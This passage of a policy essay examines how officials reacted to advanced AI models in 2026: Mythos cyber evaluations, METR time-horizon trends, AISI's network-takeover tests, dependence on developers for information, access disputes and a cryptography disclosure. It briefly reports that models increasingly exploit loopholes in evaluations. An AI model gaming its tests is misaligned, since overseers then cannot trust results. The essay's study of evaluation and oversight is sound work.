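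Rivalry with China mostly explains the limits of the order. GZERO Media cites an estimate that Chinese language models were about seven months behind American ones. A 90-day government review that delayed every release by its full length would use up about three of those months, and a 30-day review would use up one. Trump's objection makes some sense on those numbers, but it assumes that developers would stop work during the review. They could keep using the model themselves and training the next one, and much of the government's testing could happen alongside their own.

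The same rivalry can also be an argument for caution. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media that the United States could safely hold back dangerous models only while China was months away from having its own. Once the order was in place, Bessent was free to explore a similar arrangement with China, according to WIRED. So officials on both sides of the argument could cite competition with China.

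### Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped

If Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos, officials changed their minds because of a claim that was partly wrong. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on several cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Some security experts told Reuters that the fears about Mythos were overstated.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find flaws in software from the ability to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. An attacker needs both.

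Anthropic's claim about exploits is well supported. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons showed the two models as equal, partly because they used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the easier benchmarks.

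The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Greater spending on searches may explain the rise, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If a company spent $1 million on searching last year and found 10 flaws, then spent $3 million this year and found 30, its new tool may be no better than the old one.

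There is also direct evidence that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better at the task than the AI tools the project had used before. Curl is an unusually hard target, so this doesn't show how the model would do on the neglected software that many companies run.

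Epoch AI concludes that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would force organisations to fix security flaws much faster. The British authorities told banks something similar in May. Their advice was sound, even if their comparison of the model with skilled practitioners was imprecise. There is much weaker support for the more dramatic idea that Anthropic had broken cyber security.

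Epoch AI published its assessment on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order and almost four weeks after the joint statement. Officials had therefore made their main decisions before anyone had put the public evidence together. If they had waited, attackers might have acted first, and the measures they chose were modest enough to be worth taking even if Anthropic's claims had turned out to be half true.

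### Records that would settle the question

The most useful American records would be the dated drafts of the order. If a draft from before 7 April already contained a review of new models, then Mythos Preview sped up an existing plan. If the idea first appeared later that month, with a benchmark limited to hacking, the announcement was very probably its source. The drafts would also show who wrote the licensing clause, and whether anyone gave a technical reason for either 90 or 30 days.

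Bessent's calendar and Anthropic's briefing materials would show what he knew on 7 April. If CAISI or the NSA had tested the model by then, the bank meeting would no longer be an example of officials acting on a developer's word alone.

In Britain, AISI presumably knows who received its results before 13 April. If the Bank was among them, the independent test deserves more credit than the public dates suggest. Drafts of the joint statement could show where the claim about skilled practitioners came from and whether anyone at AISI objected to it.

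Supervisors' letters to individual banks would be the best evidence of whether the new understanding had any effect. Someone with access could compare what supervisors asked for in February and in August under the same rules. If supervisors now demand faster repairs and tougher recovery plans, the new understanding changed what banks have to do, but it changed very little if the only difference is an added paragraph about frontier AI.

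## Whether officials can learn as fast as AI develops

Officials reacted to Claude Mythos Preview within days, but laws take much longer. California's governor signed an AI safety bill a year after vetoing an earlier one, and the EU reached a political deal on the AI Act more than two years after it was proposed. A research finding may no longer hold by the time a rule based on it takes effect.

AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for officials, who risk acting too early or waiting too long.

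David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem with earlier technologies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

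In Collingridge's account, a government that waits at least learns what the technology does. With AI, officials may learn less by waiting, because developers have usually replaced a model by the time researchers understand it well.

Control over a model can also end suddenly, because once a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. AISI found that in June 2026 the best open model for hacking was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. At that lag, if officials heard about a restricted model in April, anyone could download a similar one some time between August and November, and few legislatures can pass a law in that time.

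### How far AI moves during a review

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is developing. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continues:

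growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Time that passes | Example | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest review under Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 60 days | A review twice as long | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| 90 days | Longest review in the order's May draft | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 1 year | From California's veto to SB 53 | 10 times | 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks |

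The model under review stays the same during those 30 days, but the best model in existence may improve. A 20% improvement would hardly matter, and testers probably couldn't detect it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66 hours. So a month-long review leaves officials' information only slightly out of date, while a year-long legislative process could leave them with a law written for much weaker models.

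However, a tenfold increase in task length doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold increase in danger, because danger also depends on the number of attackers and the strength of defences, which may not follow the trend METR measured.

### Why the trend may not hold

The measured growth rate depends partly on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Remeasuring existing models therefore raised the estimated growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

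Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier for developers to train models on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that work which is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)).

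The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the broadest case against extrapolating. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he cites data from inside two AI companies showing that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard tests) were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of this gap may arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold.

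AI is also getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. This is fast progress, though it may be slower than METR's trend. Results varied by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

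Doubts about how well AI handles messy work should reassure a labour ministry more than a cybersecurity agency. Hacking is closer to the tasks on which models improve fastest, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

Extrapolation can also underestimate AI progress. After working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR thought the use of AI in research probably explained most of this acceleration (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a year would bring about 100-fold growth instead of 10-fold. Specialists have also forecast too little progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*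 (2026), a METR researcher explains that forecasts made on 14 January for the whole year already looked much too conservative the next month.

One revision of the tasks can change the growth figure from 10 to 17, so an official can't plan around a single number. But on almost any of these estimates, a test result will be badly out of date within a year.

### How AISI's findings aged

AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview was partly out of date within weeks. In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This version took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It was also the first model to complete the simulated attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

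The improvement on the company network could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The industrial result matters more, because the April failure was no longer a reason to feel reassured. Anthropic had already given the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A rule that required tests only when a developer announced a new model would not have covered this version.

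AISI also had to revise its estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing. It measures this with its own version of the time horizon, based on self-contained hacking tasks and an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend implied, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

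By then AISI's test was becoming too easy to measure the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon, so it knew that they had improved a great deal but not by how much.

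AISI's other checks gave results closer to its 4.7-month estimate. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months. So British ministers were a little off when they told businesses in April that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, but they were right that AISI had roughly halved its estimate.

### Quick tests and slow trials

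AISI and METR can run their tests on a new model within days or weeks. A randomised trial with people takes much longer, but it can measure how much a model helps someone who lacks the necessary skills, which these tests can't.

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site ran such a trial in biology. It recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. For eight weeks they practised the kind of basic laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. According to one researcher's account, published by METR, the AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks.

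Most of the experts and professional forecasters who had tried to predict the result were surprised, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. They had reason to expect more because OpenAI's o3 model had recently done so well on its virology test. An official who saw only the score from that quicker test, and not the slower study, would probably have overestimated how much the model could help a beginner.

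However, the results came out only in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and developers had launched four new frontier models while it was running. The results are good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about those of December 2026. The trial may also have understated how much the earlier models could help a more practised user, because 40% of participants never uploaded an image to get help with an experiment.

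The results from the study's internet-only group should stay useful for longer. Experts had disagreed about how well novices would do in a laboratory without AI, and these results provide a baseline. If a later trial finds that AI raises success by 15 percentage points, the baseline will help biosecurity officials interpret that increase.

The researcher's main lesson for policy is that trials like this don't fit commercial schedules, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes that companies keep testing each new model with quick benchmarks, and that trials be run separately, perhaps every six months, to check whether the benchmarks still predict anything.

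The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on a company's servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it can't do that once people have downloaded the weights. The account therefore limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse and to dangers that people can tolerate for a few months.

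Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than staff. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder to run, because experts are more difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for judging new research.

The researcher also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about which results should trigger them. This is sensible, since a company that waited for the result could need several more months to build the safeguards.

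### Whether speed makes research easier to ignore

One view is that fast progress makes officials less likely to use research. They have less reason to study a result they expect to expire, and a ministry that spends a year consulting on a specific number may have to start again. Logan Graham of Anthropic said in May that within a year Mythos Preview would probably look "quite dumb" beside newer models. A legislator who heard that could reasonably doubt that a law about Mythos Preview was worth writing.

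The opposite view is that fast progress makes officials more likely to take up research findings, because they can overlook a gradual change but not a sudden jump. The response to Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this. After AISI's May results, the British government said that AI's hacking abilities were "advancing much faster than we expected", according to an article reposted on longform.social. Such surprise can make officials reconsider assumptions they would have kept after a small, expected improvement.

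But a jump in test results doesn't by itself make governments more interested in AI safety. Both AISI and METR found that progress in their tests sped up in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Over the next few months, several governments became less interested. The April 2026 announcement had two advantages over those results. A company was withholding a product it could have sold, and finance officials could easily see which institutions were in danger.

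If AI abilities double every few months, nearly every leading model will break a record, and officials who get an urgent briefing each time may stop treating the briefings as urgent. Some apparent jumps in ability will also be measurement errors. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could be sure how much better it was than the model before it.

The two views can both be right about different stages of uptake. A sudden result helps research reach officials and change how they think, which may take only days. Research going out of date does more damage later, when officials have to draft a rule and defend its details for a year. This fits the spring of 2026, when British authorities changed their view of the threat within weeks but added no new rules for banks. They may also have added none because supervisors already had rules they could apply more strictly.

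### Ideas that outlast their numbers

Officials can keep using a general idea after the figure behind it has changed. British cybersecurity advice in 2026 was based on the idea that attackers would soon find and use software flaws much faster, so organisations had to fix them sooner. AISI revised its estimate of how quickly hacking ability doubles, but the idea still held because every revision supported it. A bank would have much the same reason to speed up its repairs whether the doubling took eight months or four.

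METR's time-horizon chart has spread in a similar way. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and quotes Rishi Bommasani on its reach beyond the AI community. Many of these people will remember a steep curve and forget that it is based on a 50% success rate, mostly on software tasks. The curve may be enough for a finance minister to decide whether to hire more testers, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when AI could replace the ministry's lawyers.

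Officials can also keep believing a conclusion after the evidence has changed. Someone who learned in early 2025 that AI could beat virologists on a test may not have heard of the Active Site trial, and may still believe that AI gives beginners the skills to make a virus. Someone who did hear of the trial may go on believing that AI gives beginners little help long after the models have improved. Officials would be less likely to rely on outdated results if they remembered when each result was published and which model was tested.

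### Keeping rules and evidence current

More frequent reports are the simplest remedy. The 2026 international review covers evidence published before December 2025 and came out in February. If the next edition follows a year later with the same delay, the newest evidence in the latest edition will be between 2 and 14 months old. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons grow about 15-fold in 14 months. With quarterly updates and a one-month delay, the newest evidence would never be more than four months old, and time horizons would grow about twofold in that time.

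The review has begun to move in this direction by publishing shorter updates. But an official who couldn't finish a long report every year may not read four short ones. The updates also don't change any rules. They would be more useful to an official who needs to understand the problem than to one who has to set a number in a rule.

A standing team of testers can start evaluating sooner because it doesn't have to hire people and negotiate access for each new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 leading systems in two years, or about one every three and a half weeks. An agency starting from nothing would need months to match one of those evaluations.

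Even a permanent team has to keep replacing its tests as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon measure took people eight hours or less. AISI has been building harder networks with active defences to keep its tests difficult for newer models. If a government funds testers but not new tests, its team will eventually be able to report only that every model passes.

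Rules triggered by test results go further, because legislators do the slow part in advance. An "if-then" rule might require a developer to restrict access to any model that can take over a certain type of network. The legislature could spend a year debating the test and the restriction. If a model later showed that ability, the duty would apply as soon as the testers finished, perhaps in two weeks. At METR's current rate, time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks and tenfold in a year. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 works similarly but leads only to a voluntary review.

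Triggers have a problem like the one Collingridge described, because legislators have to choose the test before they know which abilities will matter. A test from 2024 might be too easy by 2026, or measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. So the law should probably specify the type of danger and the protection, and let a technical agency replace the test. That gives the agency a lot of power, so legislators would want it to publish its reasons.

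Combining quick tests with slow trials looks most promising. If a model did alarmingly well on a quick test, temporary protections would start at once. A trial would then show whether the model helped people do harm, and officials would extend the protections or lift them. In the Active Site case, this would have meant some months of unnecessary restrictions on biology questions, a real burden on scientists. That burden seems justified for a danger as severe as an engineered virus, but not for every risk that a benchmark suggests. The approach also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

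### How to measure the delay

Nobody seems to have measured how often findings about AI become outdated before officials use them. Researchers could collect all the evaluations that AISI published in one year and record when officials first cited each one, when any rule based on it took effect, and when a newer result replaced it. If most rules relied on findings that were still roughly right, the concern about speed would be exaggerated. They would have to include findings that no official ever cited, because those may have become outdated before officials could cite them.

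They could also track AISI's estimate of the doubling time, which went from eight months to 4.7. Officials' speeches, letters and consultation papers would show how long they kept using each figure after AISI had dropped it. Officials would be keeping up if the lag was a few weeks, but a lag of a year would mean that AISI's updates weren't reaching them.

An experiment could test whether sudden jumps attract more attention than gradual change. Researchers would randomly assign officials to receive either one briefing at the end of a year or four smaller ones during it, all covering the same results. They would then ask both groups how dangerous the models were and what their department should do. If the officials who got a single briefing raised their estimates of the danger more but wanted the same measures as the other group, sudden news would alarm officials more but do little to help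 them make rules.

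## Whether reliance on AI developers distorts what officials learn

Officials who want information about a new model within days usually have to get it from the company that built it, or from a testing body to which the company has given access. The companies have something to gain from the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

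Reliance on developers distorts what an official learns if it pushes her beliefs in a particular direction, away from what she would conclude if she had all the developer's information. This is different from knowing too little. An official who knows she hasn't seen a company's internal tests can allow for the gap, but one who has seen a favourable selection of them probably thinks she is well informed.

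### What developers have and regulators lack

Developers have their own models weeks or months before anyone else does, along with records of how those models behave inside the company. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before came from people who had worked inside Anthropic. Outsiders testing released products would have struggled to produce it.

Regulators also have much less money than AI developers. By early 2024, a few companies had already spent $100 million on a single training run. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, according to the Associated Press. That would give AISI about $80 million a year, which matches the £240 million it received in 2025 if that money has to last about four years.

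AISI has less trouble with staffing than its budget suggests. It has more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies, and says its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. CAISI has had more trouble keeping staff and still has no permanent head.

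Neither body can make a developer hand over a model. AISI, the best-funded testing body in the world, would need new legislation from Parliament to do so. In the United States, De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order can't require this unless Congress has already passed a law that allows it. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but Executive Order 14409 relies on companies volunteering. The European Commission, which houses the EU's AI Office, has more legal power than either body. Since August it has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale.

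### How developers can influence what officials know

The simplest way for developers to distort what officials learn is to choose what to disclose and when. On 4 August 2026, White House officials briefed a handful of technology firms on the government's new framework for testing models. Hours after the meeting ended, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. OpenAI may have told officials earlier, or it may still have been investigating, but in either case it decided when everyone else would find out.

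A selection can mislead even if every published number is correct. Suppose a company gives a model ten hacking tasks. The model succeeds 80% of the time on two of them and 10% of the time on the other eight. If the company publishes only those eight, officials see a success rate of 10%, but the average over all ten is:

(2 × 80% + 8 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 24%

An official could prevent this by asking the company to list its tests before running them.

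A developer can also choose who gets access. In September OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. This is a sensible precaution, but an academic without that access can test only the restricted version, and may correctly report that it is fairly harmless. Officials who read her paper would learn little about the version that worried OpenAI.

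The same announcement shows how companies shape the concepts that officials use. OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework, so the company decided how much hacking ability counts as critical. A minister who repeats the word accepts OpenAI's definition, perhaps without having read it. Officials don't always adopt a definition along with the term. In 2023 the British government took the term "frontier AI" from a paper that company staff had helped to write, but defined it differently.

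Finally, people move between government and industry. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford (*Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Clifford was taking a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the British agency that funds ambitious, high-risk research. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made of the conflict of interest, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for Clifford to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

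Her questions do not imply that Clifford passed on secrets, and ARIA does not regulate AI. Such moves probably more often lead officials to trust their former colleagues and see problems the way those colleagues do. But without the former company staff it has hired, AISI would understand much less of what developers tell it.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

For most of 2026 the British government seemed confident that AISI would keep getting new models early. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations to get two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But in July Onwurah's committee warned that recent American restrictions on advanced models had shown that even an ally could cut Britain off, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid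 tech cutoff* (2026).

The committee's worry was justified because the US government was controlling access to models before it had a settled procedure. By early August, De Mooy writes, the government had used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

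The framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for was supposed to bring some order to this. The administration completed it at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But at the meeting on 4 August, officials told the invited firms that they would not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October. By then outsiders still did not know whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments, one of the questions in Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*.

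By September, AISI already lacked access to one new model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use it. De Zoete pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

On 24 September Politico reported a possible reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports a senior official's explanation that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". If that is right, it is hard to see how AISI got Astra early,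 unless the American agencies had already finished testing it. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week telling the United Nations that AISI should have a leading role in AI safety. President Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

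On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI could test leading models before release. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, but he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

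Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably lacked access to Anthropic's models for longer, since it had already gone without Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. It may have lost access to OpenAI's models for less time, and if OpenAI had nothing new to share in those weeks, AISI may have missed nothing.

Seventeen days is a short time even in AI, since at the rate METR measures, the length of task that the best models can complete grows by about 11% in that time. But testing before release is useful mainly because the company can still fix what the testers find, and AISI loses that opportunity if the release falls within the 17 days.

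### Why AISI had so little protection

AISI depends on developers' goodwill. The companies that build the leading models are American and need their own government's cooperation far more than Britain's. The White House had shown that summer that it could shut down a company's products, while AISI could not even fine a developer for refusing a test. This made the choice easy for a company that received the September request.

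AISI's money and reputation made little difference to its access to models. They help it hire good testers and write good tests, which is why developers find it useful to work with. But a developer can value AISI's advice and still withhold a model because the US government has asked it to.

In this case, the American government limited what British officials could learn more than the developers did. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with AISI voluntarily for years. What officials in London learn therefore depends on relations between the two governments as well as on companies' motives. Narayan seemed to accept this. When Bloomberg asked him how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

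### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 officials had to rely on AI developers for a finding that almost nobody else could check. The NSA and two other American agencies issued a warning on 2 December, saying only that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. They did not name the companies or describe the discoveries. Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the warning was about that research.

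On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, cleared this up by telling journalists that the discovery concerned different algorithms and was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the NSA through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those were questions for the NSA.

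The companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves on Saturday. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they explained that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

A few companies knew more than the public did. On Wednesday eight technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, issued a statement supporting the government's call to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," but said he couldn't give details (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

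There are good reasons to believe the weaknesses are real. Two companies that compete fiercely found them separately. Both are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and companies rarely take on that much work to support a false claim. The NCSC's confirmation is also strong evidence, because the agency belongs to a signals intelligence service with its own cryptographers. But Whitehouse did not say whether those cryptographers had repeated the work. If they only read the NSA's account, there has been one government check rather than two.

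How serious the weaknesses are is harder to judge. The three American agencies wrote that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA said they reached this view "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies want to continue their research and presumably want to avoid a panic, so they have an interest in giving this reassurance, though it may well be right.

The agencies do not seem to have simply accepted the companies' view. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, and the companies' joint statement suggests that they are continuing it. The NSA did not immediately reply to a question about this. If the report is correct, the NSA took the danger more seriously than the companies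 wanted it to. The NCSC also reached its own conclusion about timing. It kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, though Whitehouse warned organisations that had treated the British deadlines as optional that they "aren't optional". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately.

Anthropic was much more open in July about two other findings, which it described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody was yet using. The other was a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither put any working system at risk, so Anthropic could explain them safely.

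Some of the July findings are also much easier to check than others. A blog post on cryptography, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it forges signatures. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster, like the one on AES, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

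Companies could sometimes prove that they have a complete attack without revealing the method. An outsider would create a key pair, keep the private key, and ask the company to sign a message the outsider chose. A valid signature would show that the attack works. But this procedure would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to carry out. Given those limits, telling governments first was probably the best option in December, but it would be a bad precedent for findings that don't help attackers, such as the results of a test for deception.

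### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this account, Anthropic frightens officials into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

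Some costs of regulation hurt small companies more than large ones. If every developer has to spend $10 million on testing and paperwork, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes $10 billion and 20% for one that makes $50 million. A large developer might reasonably accept that expense if it drives out some competitors.

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed his September call for a slowdown with specific proposals in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require the leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks, who still advises the president,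 called this plan "regulatory capture" too.

Parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The duties would fall on the leading developers, including Anthropic, and a government that can block training can block Anthropic's. The law that California passed in 2025, which Anthropic supported, also puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A defender of the charge could reply that thresholds tend to fall over time, and that a waiting period for everyone would help whichever company was ahead when it began. But a waiting period would also give companies outside the law, such as those in China, time to catch up.

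The US testing framework is a better example of a rule that favours large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big developers have read it, while the government left most open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can at least read a published law and work out what it has to do. Groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Yet the administration had designed the arrangement to be light and voluntary, partly at Sacks's urging.

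Even if Anthropic does benefit from its warnings, they may still be true. A company's motive affects how often it would give a warning if there were no danger, and therefore how much an official should change her mind when she hears one:

chance that the danger is real = true warnings ÷ (true warnings + false warnings)

Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a developer warns officials about 18 of them. It also likes the attention, so it gives the same warning about 48 of the 80 harmless models. The chance that a warning is true is 18 ÷ 66, or 27%, only a little above the 20% an official would have assumed without it. If each warning instead cost the developer sales, it might falsely warn about only 8 harmless models, and the chance would rise to 18 ÷ 26, or 69%.

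An independent test can make up for the developer's motive. Suppose a testing body examines all 66 models in the more self-interested case and gives the right answer 90% of the time. It would confirm about 16 of the true warnings and 5 of the false ones, so a confirmed warning would have a 77% chance of being true. That is higher than the chance for an unchecked warning that reduced the developer's sales.

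So an official needs to find out whether anyone without Anthropic's motives has checked its claims, which she can do without settling the argument about what those motives are. In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales of Claude Mythos Preview, at least for a while, and later evidence mostly supported its claim about the model's ability to write exploits. Amodei's proposals for outside testing and embedded evaluators would also give officials more ways to contradict him, which is some evidence that he isn't trying to mislead them. But if developers could choose and pay their own testers, they would gain an official endorsement while regulators learned little.

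### What could make officials less dependent

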